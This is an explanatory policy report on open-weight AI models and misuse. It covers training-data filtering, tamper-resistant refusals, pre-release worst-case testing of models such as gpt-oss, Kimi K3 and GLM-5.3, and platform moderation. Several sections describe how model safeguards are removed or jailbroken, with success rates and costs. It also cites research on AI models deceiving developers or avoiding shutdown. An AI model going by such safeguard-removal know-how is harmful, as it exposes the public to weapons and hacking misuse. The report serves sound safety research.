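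Closing open weights would have made no difference in the bombing cases where the tool is known, since the people involved used ChatGPT. It could matter more if the safeguards on hosted models become harder to get around, because an attacker without a capable model stripped of its safeguards would still have to risk using a service that keeps records. I think this is the best argument for closing the weights of future models with serious biological abilities. It is a poor argument for closing the weights of all models, because smaller ones add little to what attackers can already download, and hospitals, researchers and countries such as Qatar would lose models they use.

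## Can a model be built so that removing its safeguards gains little?

A developer can filter dangerous material out of a model's training text, so that removing the model's refusals exposes little dangerous knowledge. This works fairly well for biology in small models, although a determined person can still train the model on the missing material. Nobody seems to have published a test of this filtering for explosives. Attempts to make the refusals themselves hard to remove have been much less successful.

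### How to filter 550 billion tokens

The best-known test of data filtering comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AISI. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed biology material that might be relevant to weapons.

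Checking hundreds of millions of documents with a large model would cost too much, so the researchers screened them in two stages. They first had Llama 3.3 list key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Software then searched the training text for those terms and cleared any document that contained fewer than two. This step cleared about 92% of the documents at almost no cost.

A small classifier (software that learns to sort text from labelled examples) then read the remaining documents and separated those about the dangerous topics from those that merely used a word like "pathogen". The screening took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

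The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the main training text. Much of that must have been harmless, but the researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They added other text to the training set so that all the models got the same amount.

The researchers measured the result with public multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology, a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The questions were easy to game, because always picking the longest of the four options scored 46%, whereas random guessing should score 25%. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side.

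In the harder format, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They showed no clear decline on everyday reasoning, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology. However, the team had trained the unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the original questions, not far above the score from always picking the longest answer, so the filter had less knowledge to suppress than it would in a leading model.

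### How long the ignorance lasts

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for another 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) on 305 million tokens of relevant biology. After this training, the filtered models still had less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. Earlier defences, which developers had added after pre-training, usually failed within several hundred steps.

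Retraining on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics. This resistance is an advantage of filtering, since people who adapt a model for ordinary work can accidentally weaken its other safeguards. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) judge in the Singapore Consensus that no other current safeguard is as hard to remove from a published model.

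Reversing the filter is still not difficult in absolute terms. The 305 million tokens amount to about 0.06% of the original training text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that it would take less than $100 of computing. That may be a little low, because it is based on a run in which the models did not fully recover, but O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more steps would add very little to the cost.

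The researchers expect the main obstacle to be finding the right text. Their own retraining material, which was meant to be fairly harmless, came from a research project that had spent more than $200,000 on its documents and test questions. Collecting something similar might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require an expert's help, and an attacker who has such an expert may not need the model.

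A weakness of this argument is that only one person has to do the work. Makers of stripped models already post them for everyone to download, and somebody could do the same with a filtered model after restoring the missing knowledge. After that first upload, the cost of the text would no longer be an obstacle for later users.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, tested data filtering in a case where the excluded data are easy to find. They used protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences and help biologists predict what a mutation will do. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights, leaving out proteins from viruses. The filtered models got worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting other proteins.

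The missing sequences are in public databases, and training the largest model on them restored its performance for at most about $80. Filtering also had an uneven effect. On one of the main tests, predicting the effects of mutations, most of the drop in performance came from a single family of viruses. These tests measure skill with viral proteins and don't show whether anyone could use a model to cause harm.

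### Pushing the model away from a subject

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), of the Swiss university EPFL, tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. They filtered medical text out of the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Then, at regular intervals during pre-training, they used some of the discarded text to push the model's weights away from accurate predictions about medicine.

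Among models with about 1 billion weights, one protected only by filtering caught up with an unfiltered one after training on 100,000 tokens of medical papers. The suppressed model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. This ratio grew with model size, from about three in the smallest model. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's original training data, and every method in the study failed after a similarly small amount of training.

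Filtering failed after 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study but held past 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, most likely because the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it predicted the wording of medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did, and a model can make much of that progress by learning vocabulary and style. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions. Someone planning an attack needs correct answers, so the second measure is more relevant, though neither is a very close measure of practical help.

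O'Brien and colleagues also tried supplementing filtering by teaching their models false information about the dangerous topics. This helped little and sometimes raised the models' scores. They suspect that the fake biology made the models more familiar with the subject and so better at guessing.

### Does filtering still work in larger models?

Leading open-weight models have far more weights than any of these. The larger gpt-oss model, for example, has about 17 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Nobody has published a comparable filtering experiment on a model that size, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models.

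The trend so far is encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) also used medicine as a stand-in and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They filtered out individual tokens as well as whole documents. If an article about farming contains one sentence about disease, a document filter has to keep or remove the whole article.

The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. On medical exam questions, the token-filtered model scored close to chance. Its scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other sciences or the humanities.

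Filtering had a bigger effect in the larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found the same with proteins, and they cite a similar result in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) for language models of up to 5 billion weights. That paper mainly proposes confining a dangerous ability to one part of the model during training. The developer could then cut that part out before publishing the weights and keep the complete version for trusted users.

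The retraining results were less encouraging. At 1.8 billion weights, Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model took only about 1.5 times as much medical text to restore as a model whose knowledge they had tried to remove after training. That is far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. A token-filtered model took about 13 times as much.

Rathi and Radford also warn that, as models grow, a sufficiently capable one might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. A filter will always miss some, since even their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and adding more errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this makes the model less capable.

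Token filtering did not stop a model from learning which questions to refuse, even though it left the model knowing less about the subject. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

### What developers say they filter

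Many developers report some filtering of training data, including Meta for Llama 3 and Google for Gemma 3. Filtering is also the usual safeguard for biological models. The training data for Evo 2, which works with DNA, leave out viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants. But when O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the leading developers' statements in 2025, they found that none gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or whether the filtering had worked.

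Reflection AI gives a little more detail about Beam. It removed duplicate text, personal data and sexual content from Beam's training data, and it says future filtering will include detection designed for individual harms. Beam scored high on questions about dangerous pathogens, as one would expect if that knowledge had not been filtered out.

OpenAI filtered the training text for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues report that the filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's own worst-case test of the model. Developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to work out why filtering failed there and succeeded in *Deep Ignorance*. The filter may have missed too much, or gpt-oss, a much larger model, may have learned enough from what remained. Either way, a model card's mention of filtering is weak evidence of safety unless the developer also reports what knowledge the finished model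 contains.

### When the user supplies the missing facts

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the summaries. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summaries, so the two defences complement each other. No combination of defences worked when the testers both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

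O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right document can also read it, so the model adds little. That is a good answer when the user wants a single fact, but it is less convincing when a beginner has a difficult paper and may want the model to explain it or apply it to a problem the paper doesn't mention. The experiment doesn't show how well a filtered model would do that, because every answer was in the summary.

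The same gap affects troubleshooting, which may be where a model helps most when a subject is widely published. A user can paste a set of instructions into the chat and ask what went wrong. A model that never learned the subject should give worse advice than one that did, but nobody has measured how much worse.

### From pathogens to explosives

Biology may be an unusually good case for filtering. Casper and colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that filtering works when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, but much less well for niche topics or behaviours such as rudeness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar distinction between broad domains and narrow behaviours.

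Explosives are an intermediate case, because the instructions are a niche topic but the chemistry behind them is part of an ordinary education and also appears in writing about mining, fertiliser and fireworks. A filter that removed all of this would leave a model of little use to a chemistry student or a quarry's safety officer. If it removed only the instructions, the model would keep most of the background and might work out some of what was removed.

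It is unclear how much a model could infer about material left out of its training. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred facts that no single training document contained. In the protein experiments, however, models trained without a family of viruses mostly failed to fill the gap from what they knew about other viruses. Chemistry probably gives a model more to reason from, because its general principles apply across many substances.

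The medical experiments give a rough idea of how much suppressing one subject harms a model's performance on neighbouring ones. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest suppressed model, error on biology questions rose about a seventh as much as error on medical ones. That is tolerable when medicine is standing in for a dangerous subject, but explosives and chemistry could overlap more, and many customers pay for help with chemistry. Researchers could test this safely by filtering out a harmless branch of chemistry, such as dyes, and measuring how well the model does on the rest.

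Filtering also loses much of its value when the removed information is easy to find, as it is for common explosives. A user could supply the instructions in the chat or retrain the model on them without an expert's help. Filtering should therefore help most against misuse that requires rare, specialised knowledge, such as some work with pathogens, and least against common explosives, which appear in most of the known cases.

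### The same filter in a censor's hands

*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) objects that the methods that keep virology out of a model can keep out anything else. Simple filters can delete a particular historical event from the training data, and better classifiers can remove a point of view. Someone who filters or manipulates public data can also influence models built by other developers, who may never find out.

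The objection matters for re-alignment. Perplexity could get direct answers about Chinese politics out of DeepSeek's R1 because the model had learned the facts and was only evading the questions. Had DeepSeek kept those subjects out of the training text, Perplexity would have had to teach them to the model first, which it could have done because histories of China are easy to get. Filtering is therefore a poor tool for suppressing well-documented history, just as it is weak against widely published weapons information.

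Filtering out weapons knowledge still makes a model less useful to legitimate users such as vaccine researchers. The developer of a downloadable model can't make an exception for verified users, as a company hosting a model can.

### Making refusals hard to remove

Other researchers have accepted that the model will know dangerous things and tried to make its refusals harder to remove. The modest aim is to make harmful retraining so slow and expensive that few people will bother. A more ambitious aim is a model that becomes useless for any task if somebody retrains it for harm, which Peter Henderson and colleagues called a "self-destructing" model in 2023.

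Several methods from 2024, including TAR and circuit breaking, raised hopes that such a model could be built. With TAR, the best known, the developer repeatedly simulates an attempt to retrain the model for harm during training, then adjusts the weights so that the next attempt makes less progress. Inventors often reported that such defences survived thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of harmful retraining.

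Those numbers did not hold up when other people tested the defences. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, the best ones lasted only several hundred steps in such tests. Inventors have to guess how an attacker will behave, so a defence may stop only the attempts its inventor thought of.

In August 2026, researchers from the University of Waterloo in Canada and FAR.AI, a non-profit AI security group, presented a much broader test, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They got all 21 open-weight models they studied to give harmful answers while keeping at least 90% of each model's score on a test of general ability.

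The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* slightly overstates the result. None of the 21 models tested had more than 8 billion weights, so they were not the most capable available. Some were base models, which had little or no refusal training to defeat. Two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, were about as vulnerable in a brief check, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

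The most informative results are for five versions of a Llama model to which other researchers had added defences. TAR was the only one that clearly reduced the worst outcome, by 0.12 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. But even before any tampering, the TAR version scored about 18% on the test of general ability, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

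Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, and all seven failed. Two of them cut Llama's general score to between 7% and 9%, about what random guessing would give on a test with ten options per question. A developer that wants people to use its model won't accept a score that low, and an attacker could use an undefended model instead.

Results were better against a deliberately weak form of retraining, where careful tuning of one defence reduced a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could be useful to a company worried about losing its safeguards by accident. It wouldn't stop people who remove safeguards on purpose, because they have no reason to limit their retraining.

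All these failures probably occurred because training a finished model changes it only superficially. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training left a model's abilities intact under a thin layer of new behaviour. Removing that layer is much easier than teaching a model a subject from scratch. The Waterloo study tested refusals, not filtered models, so its results are not evidence against filtering.

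### Teaching good conduct from the start

If late training is shallow, developers could try to teach good behaviour earlier. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) observed in *Alignment Pretraining* that a language model's training text is full of stories and articles about AI systems that lie or seize power. They suspected that models learn from these how an AI is supposed to act.

Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights. For one of them, about 1% of the training text consisted of millions of artificial documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. The researchers asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the extra documents. On textbook questions that the documents hadn't covered, the rate fell from 40% to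 6%.

Filtering out most discussion of AI helped less, reducing bad choices only to 31%. Much of the benefit of the added documents came from the last tenth of pre-training, so a developer might not have to restart pre-training from scratch. Scores on tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

It is unclear whether such habits would survive someone trying to remove them. The explainer *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* raises the hope that they would be harder to remove than refusals taught afterwards. Tice and colleagues found that the difference between the model with good examples and the ordinary one persisted through ordinary post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the second.

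But that later training was meant to make the models safer, while someone removing a model's safeguards would be trying to make it less safe. Another of their results suggests that behavior learned early in training can change a great deal. They gave one model extra documents about badly behaved AIs, which made it behave slightly worse at first. After the same post-training as the others, it behaved better than the ordinary model.

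The scenarios were also about an AI's own conduct, such as whether it would deceive its developers or avoid being shut down. A model could do well on all of them and still explain how to make a weapon to someone who asked. Refusing such a request is a behaviour, and so far it has been much easier to change a model's behaviour by retraining it than to add knowledge it lacks. The idea is reasonable, but there is no evidence yet that it works against weapons misuse.

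### How the defences compare

| Defence | What it protects | Best evidence | Cost | Known limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model | Held through 305 million tokens of retraining (O'Brien and colleagues) | Under 1% more computing; about 8% of documents lost | Users can supply the missing facts or retrain cheaply if they have the text |
| Suppression during pre-training | Makes missing knowledge harder to restore | About 20 times as much retraining as filtering alone (Glarou and Jaggi) | Some loss in neighbouring subjects | Still quick to undo; tested only on medicine, in small models |
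| Tamper-resistant refusals | Keeps the model refusing after someone changes it | Some success against weak retraining (Hossain and colleagues) | Sometimes most of the model's general ability | No defence withstood full-strength tests |
| Early examples of good conduct | The AI's own choices | Bad choices fell from 45% to 9% (Tice and colleagues) | Up to 4 percentage points of general ability | No published test against deliberate removal or on weapons requests |

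Filtering the training data is the only one of the four methods with good evidence that it makes a model less dangerous once its safeguards are removed. It costs little enough that developers of capable models have little excuse for not trying it on biology. It needs a narrow target and a check that the finished model lacks the targeted knowledge.

Filtering also protects only the models that developers apply it to. An attacker who finds that one model lacks the knowledge they need can download another, including capable models already in circulation. Like closing weights, filtering would therefore help only with abilities that open-weight models don't have yet, and only if every developer close to reaching them filters too. A single capable model without a filter would give attackers most of what the others had left out.

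## What can developers test and decide before they publish weights?

Before publishing weights, a developer can test a version of the model with its safeguards removed, then decide whether to release, delay or restrict the model. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in 2025 and published the results. Few other developers have reported anything similar. In summer 2026, the public tests that preceded the release of two leading Chinese models' weights covered hacking but not weapons.

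### Testing the model an attacker would have

Developers of open-weight models have usually reported how often the model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that refusal rates describe only the published version, which a determined attacker will change. They instead used worst-case testing, which evaluates a model with its safeguards removed and, ideally, after further training for harm.

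Testing the ordinary version of a model and testing a modified version can give very different results. One of OpenAI's tests requires long written answers about creating biological threats, and human experts score about 20% on it. The ordinary gpt-oss scored close to zero because it refused to answer, while the version that OpenAI had modified scored higher than the experts. A developer that tested only the ordinary version would have reported a reassuring result that no longer held once somebody modified the weights.

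OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the level the company calls "High", and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. A model counts as High in biology if it gives novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI assumed that the attacker had technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

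OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3) and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that it had already judged to be below High. In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was good at written questions but fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which may be the help a novice needs most. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran further tests in which the modified model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

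The modifications barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. The model had never refused a request in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as stopping too early. In simulated attacks on computer networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

An internal advisory group concluded that the modified model had not reached High in either subject. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to publish the weights. They also found that on most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss.

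The team did not modify the other open-weight models in the same way as gpt-oss, so the comparison understated their worst case. This makes it more believable that the release added little. But the team had limited training material and used fairly simple tools. People who downloaded gpt-oss can keep combining it with better tools for years, so a worst-case test estimates the risk only for the methods available at the time of the test.

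OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided whether to release gpt-oss. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the company measured the model against a changing baseline, under its own framework and without outside oversight. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that small increases in risk can add up, and they advise developers to weigh a model's total risk as well as its marginal risk.

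### Kimi K3, tested four days before its planned release

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. It covers only hacking, so it is not evidence either way about explosives, chemistry or biology.

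Kimi K3 did well for an open-weight model but much worse than the best hosted ones. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes also tested it on 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. It never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code, while the best models managed it for 20 flaws on average.

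The institutes did not modify Kimi K3, but its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack, so the test was already close to a worst case for refusals. It was not a full worst-case test because nobody had trained the model further to improve its hacking. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited the institutes to a small selection of tests.

If the results had been alarming, Moonshot would have had only four days to act on them, and the announcement does not suggest that the institutes could have stopped the release. UK AISI planned to run its own fuller tests on Kimi K3 after the weights came out, too late for the findings to affect the decision to release them. Moonshot went on to publish the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

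### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Three weeks later another Chinese company, Z.ai, decided to hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for about two weeks because of the model's hacking skills, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on 14 August. Selected partners would get access while Z.ai finished its security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. It planned to offer the most sensitive functions only to verified users. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said this was the first time, as far as he knew, that a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

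Z.ai then published the weights. In *GLM-5.3*, its page for the model, the company says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during training. The page shows more than 410,000 downloads in a month. It gives detailed scores for coding and hacking but no results from the safety assessment, so an outsider cannot tell what Z.ai tested, found or changed.

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. At the top of that range, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in the set. Even at the bottom, someone who could make three independent attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing the safeguards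 at about $1,200.

The same techniques failed against Claude, which is also protected by Anthropic's hosted filters. Anthropic also has a stake in its comparison because it competes with Z.ai. But Z.ai had acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model after publication, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

Losing control of GLM-5.3 also mattered because the model was good at hacking. In Anthropic's tests on Chrome flaws, cited by Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted users because of its hacking skills, managed 56. The difference is too small to say with confidence which model is better. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* had suggested that alarm about hacking with open-weight models might be greater than the threat justified,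 citing Kimi K3's failure to complete any of the most serious attacks. Anthropic's results six weeks later made that argument much less reassuring.

### What the delay achieved

The delay probably helped defenders most. Software companies can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, so two weeks of early access can help. Axios reports that Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. But Z.ai announced that total on the day the delay began, and there seems to be no public count of what the partners found or fixed in the following two weeks. Anthropic gave its own vetted partners months with Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws.

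The delay did much less for the safeguards. Z.ai's screening and monitoring don't cover copies that people run themselves, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the refusal training did not hold up well. Nobody can tell whether Z.ai's extra work improved that training without a test of the same model from before the delay.

There is no sign that the delay reduced the risk of weapons misuse. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so its knowledge of biology is probably similar. GLM-5.2 had scored well above the median expert on questions about dangerous pathogens. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks, all of which had both legitimate and harmful uses.

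Z.ai's delay set a precedent. When a developer pauses publicly, outsiders can ask what it is testing, and other companies may have to explain why they did not pause. The pause would be more useful if a bad result could stop the release. Z.ai gave an approximate publication date when it announced the tests, which suggests that it already expected to go ahead.

### What developers disclose

Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025, one from each developer. They checked for five kinds of safeguard: removing unsafe training data, making the model resist tampering, testing it after tampering, releasing it in stages, and tracing where copies go. The documentation for six families covered the training data, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only gpt-oss had a report on tests after tampering. None of the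 documentation mentioned the other three safeguards.

For four of the ten models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Z.ai's earlier GLM-4.5, the developers mentioned none of the five. Casper and colleagues note that developers may do more than they write down. Several developers also publish separate filters that users can run alongside a model. The survey stops in October 2025, so it doesn't cover Z.ai's delay in August 2026. That delay was a clear change, since Z.ai had previously said nothing about staged release, but the company still published no test of a modified model.

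| Model | Who tested it before the weights came out | Subjects reported | Tested with safeguards removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI and SecureBio | Biology and hacking | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Hacking | No, though its safeguards did not block the hacking tests |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Hacking | No such test reported |

Outsiders can do some of the missing testing after publication. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the weights came out and called the model's safeguards and security "mixed". That can help a company choose which model to run, but it came too late to inform the decision to publish.

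### Should developers try to break their own safeguards?

Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism proposes that developers try to remove a leading model's safeguards before publishing its weights, and that they publish the results. If the safeguards come off and the model is highly capable, he thinks the developer should restrict or cancel the release. OpenAI reported such a test of gpt-oss, in which the modified version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Hadley overlooks this test when he says he knows of no major open-weight release that had one.

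The first half of the proposal would have a predictable result. TamperBench got harmful answers from all 21 open-weight models it tested, so for now a developer should assume that someone will remove the refusals. Asking every developer to test for this would still make it harder to present a refusal rate as proof of safety. It would also show how much time and money the removal takes, which would be useful to know if models differ widely.

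The more useful test is what a model can do after its refusals are removed. In OpenAI's study, the decision depended on whether the modified model could help a novice more than other models already did, not on how easily the refusals could be removed. Hadley also wants testers to measure a model's willingness to help separately from the value of its help, which is harder to measure. OpenAI had expert scores for comparison but did not run a trial with novices.

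A full worst-case test is expensive. OpenAI had its own best training methods and specialist biology questions, which a small company or a university would not have. Smaller developers could run a cheaper test by removing the model's refusals without trying to increase its knowledge. Those whose models are much less capable than existing ones have less reason to do even that. A developer testing its own model also has a motive not to try very hard. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, companies may add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation. An outside tester with early access to the weights would be more credible.

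Publishing test results also carries a small risk, because a detailed account of how a safeguard failed shows readers how to defeat it. OpenAI handled this by describing its methods only in general terms and not releasing the modified weights. Other developers could do the same and still report the scores, the cost and which models they used for comparison.

### Choosing what to release

If a model adds little to the risk of weapons misuse even with its safeguards removed, a full release is reasonable. Releasing it can also help defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a recent break-in after safeguards on leading American models had prevented those models from helping.

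Delaying a release makes sense when developers can use the time, for example to fix software flaws or complete a test whose result could change the plan. It does little about a danger that will be just as great after the delay.

A developer can also publish a smaller model and keep the largest one hosted, or publish a model trained on filtered data. Z.ai published the 320 billion weights of GLM-5.3 Flash while it was still holding back the full model, which has 753 billion. A smaller model should contain less specialist knowledge, but one with 320 billion weights is still large, and the developer would also need to test that version with its safeguards removed.

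With vetted access, only approved users can use the most capable model. Anthropic used this approach for Mythos Preview, and Özcan and colleagues suggest that verified users might one day get some weights for approved purposes. But a single leaked copy of the weights would end the arrangement. Developers can avoid this risk by hosting the model for those users, who then lose the privacy of running it themselves.

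Casper and colleagues discuss several technical compromises. One is to split a model between the user's machine and the developer's, but this slows the model down and may allow attackers to reconstruct the missing part. Another is to release an encrypted model that needs the developer's help to process each request. This currently works only for models with tens of millions of weights, which are thousands of times too small to be useful here. For a leading model, the practical choice is still between hosting it and releasing its weights.

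A developer can reasonably publish the weights of a model that mainly repeats public information about explosives. If a model could help novices complete difficult work with pathogens, the developer should keep the weights private and at most offer access through a hosted service. The decision is harder when a test shows that a model helps somewhat but nobody can say how much of that help would carry over to a real laboratory. The developer can still publish later, which is a reason to wait in such cases, provided it uses the time to find out.

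### If a rival publishes anyway

Critics often object that holding back a model achieves nothing if a competitor releases an equivalent one, and they are partly right. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. If OpenAI had kept gpt-oss closed, attackers would have lost very little, and less than users who preferred an American model.

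The objection is much weaker for a developer that is ahead. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the test with the Chrome flaws, which in this version gives credit for partial progress, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. No other open-weight model in Z.ai's comparison came close, so Z.ai could argue only that attackers would soon have the same capability, not that they already had it. Since the best open-weight models have trailed hosted ones by four to seven months in hacking, withholding GLM-5.3 might have given defenders a few months instead of the two weeks they got.

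No one has measured how far the leading open-weight developer is ahead of the next in biology, so a company that cites its rivals to justify publishing weights is mostly guessing. It can check the most important part of that argument by removing the safeguards from the best models already available and running the same biology tests on them as on its own model. OpenAI skipped this step because it lacked the capacity, although the weights of all three open-weight models in its comparison were free to download.

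## What can hosting platforms and service providers do about copies in circulation?

Hosting platforms can make models stripped of safeguards harder to find and slower to spread, but they can't recall copies already downloaded. Inference providers have more control over the largest models, because few people own a machine that can run one, but neither they nor hosting platforms can do much about small models already on people's laptops.

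### Where Hugging Face draws the line

Hugging Face's content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that tries to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces the clause as it stood in May 2026. The clause doesn't obviously cover a model that never refuses, since the maker can say it was built only to answer questions. The developer of one program for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the process "turns a model into an answering machine".

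Whether a model breaks a rule about design depends heavily on how its maker describes it. If two people post nearly identical files and only one advertises hacking, only that person clearly breaks the rule. The clause is also about computers, so it doesn't cover explosives or pathogens. Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content, but ConductAtlas points out that the platform sets no criteria for doing so.

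One part of the policy depends on what a model could do, whatever its maker intended. Before uploading anything, users must take steps to minimise the risk that it could be used to generate pro-terror material or child sexual exploitation material. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* labels this a duty on Australian users. Someone who had removed a model's refusals would struggle to meet it. If the duty were applied strictly to everyone, it could also catch many ordinary open-weight models, which answered a good share of the terrorism requests in the July benchmark.

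GitHub, the code-sharing site, has a rule somewhere in between. GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* bans projects that encourage or suggest using AI to create violent extremist content. GitHub considers both how a project is configured and how its author markets it. Configuration is the better test, because anyone can easily rewrite a description. GitHub's *Active malware or exploits* expressly permits security research that attackers could also use, and restricts it only in rare cases of widespread abuse.

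### One removal in October

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed and a name that advertised it for offensive hacking. CAISI had rated the original the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as Fasano and colleagues note.

When Stokel-Walker investigated for the news site Transformer in November, the same maker still had another copy of GLM-5.3 on the platform with its safeguards removed. Users had to accept conditions to get the files, and the maker claimed that the model refused just 7.5% of harmful requests. Other developers described their version as built for offensive cybersecurity and said it had produced working ransomware in tests. That version seems to break the rule on malicious code at least as plainly as the model Hugging Face removed. The company did not respond when asked why it had treated the models differently.

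The simplest explanation is that somebody reported one model and not the others. Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face steps in only after users report a model, and Hugging Face promised in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) to intervene in disputes "only when necessary". Reporting is also awkward because a report on a repository opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page. The model's maker can see the complaint, and the discussion may draw attention to the model.

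### Removing a model and tracing its copies

Removing a model from a site stops people who would have found it there and wouldn't look further. It also burdens legitimate users of the same file, and sometimes many others if the host suspends a whole account. One of the three largest repackagers in the study by 10a Labs has converted more than 26,000 models. Models stripped of safeguards are incidental to that work, so suspending the account would mostly remove ordinary models.

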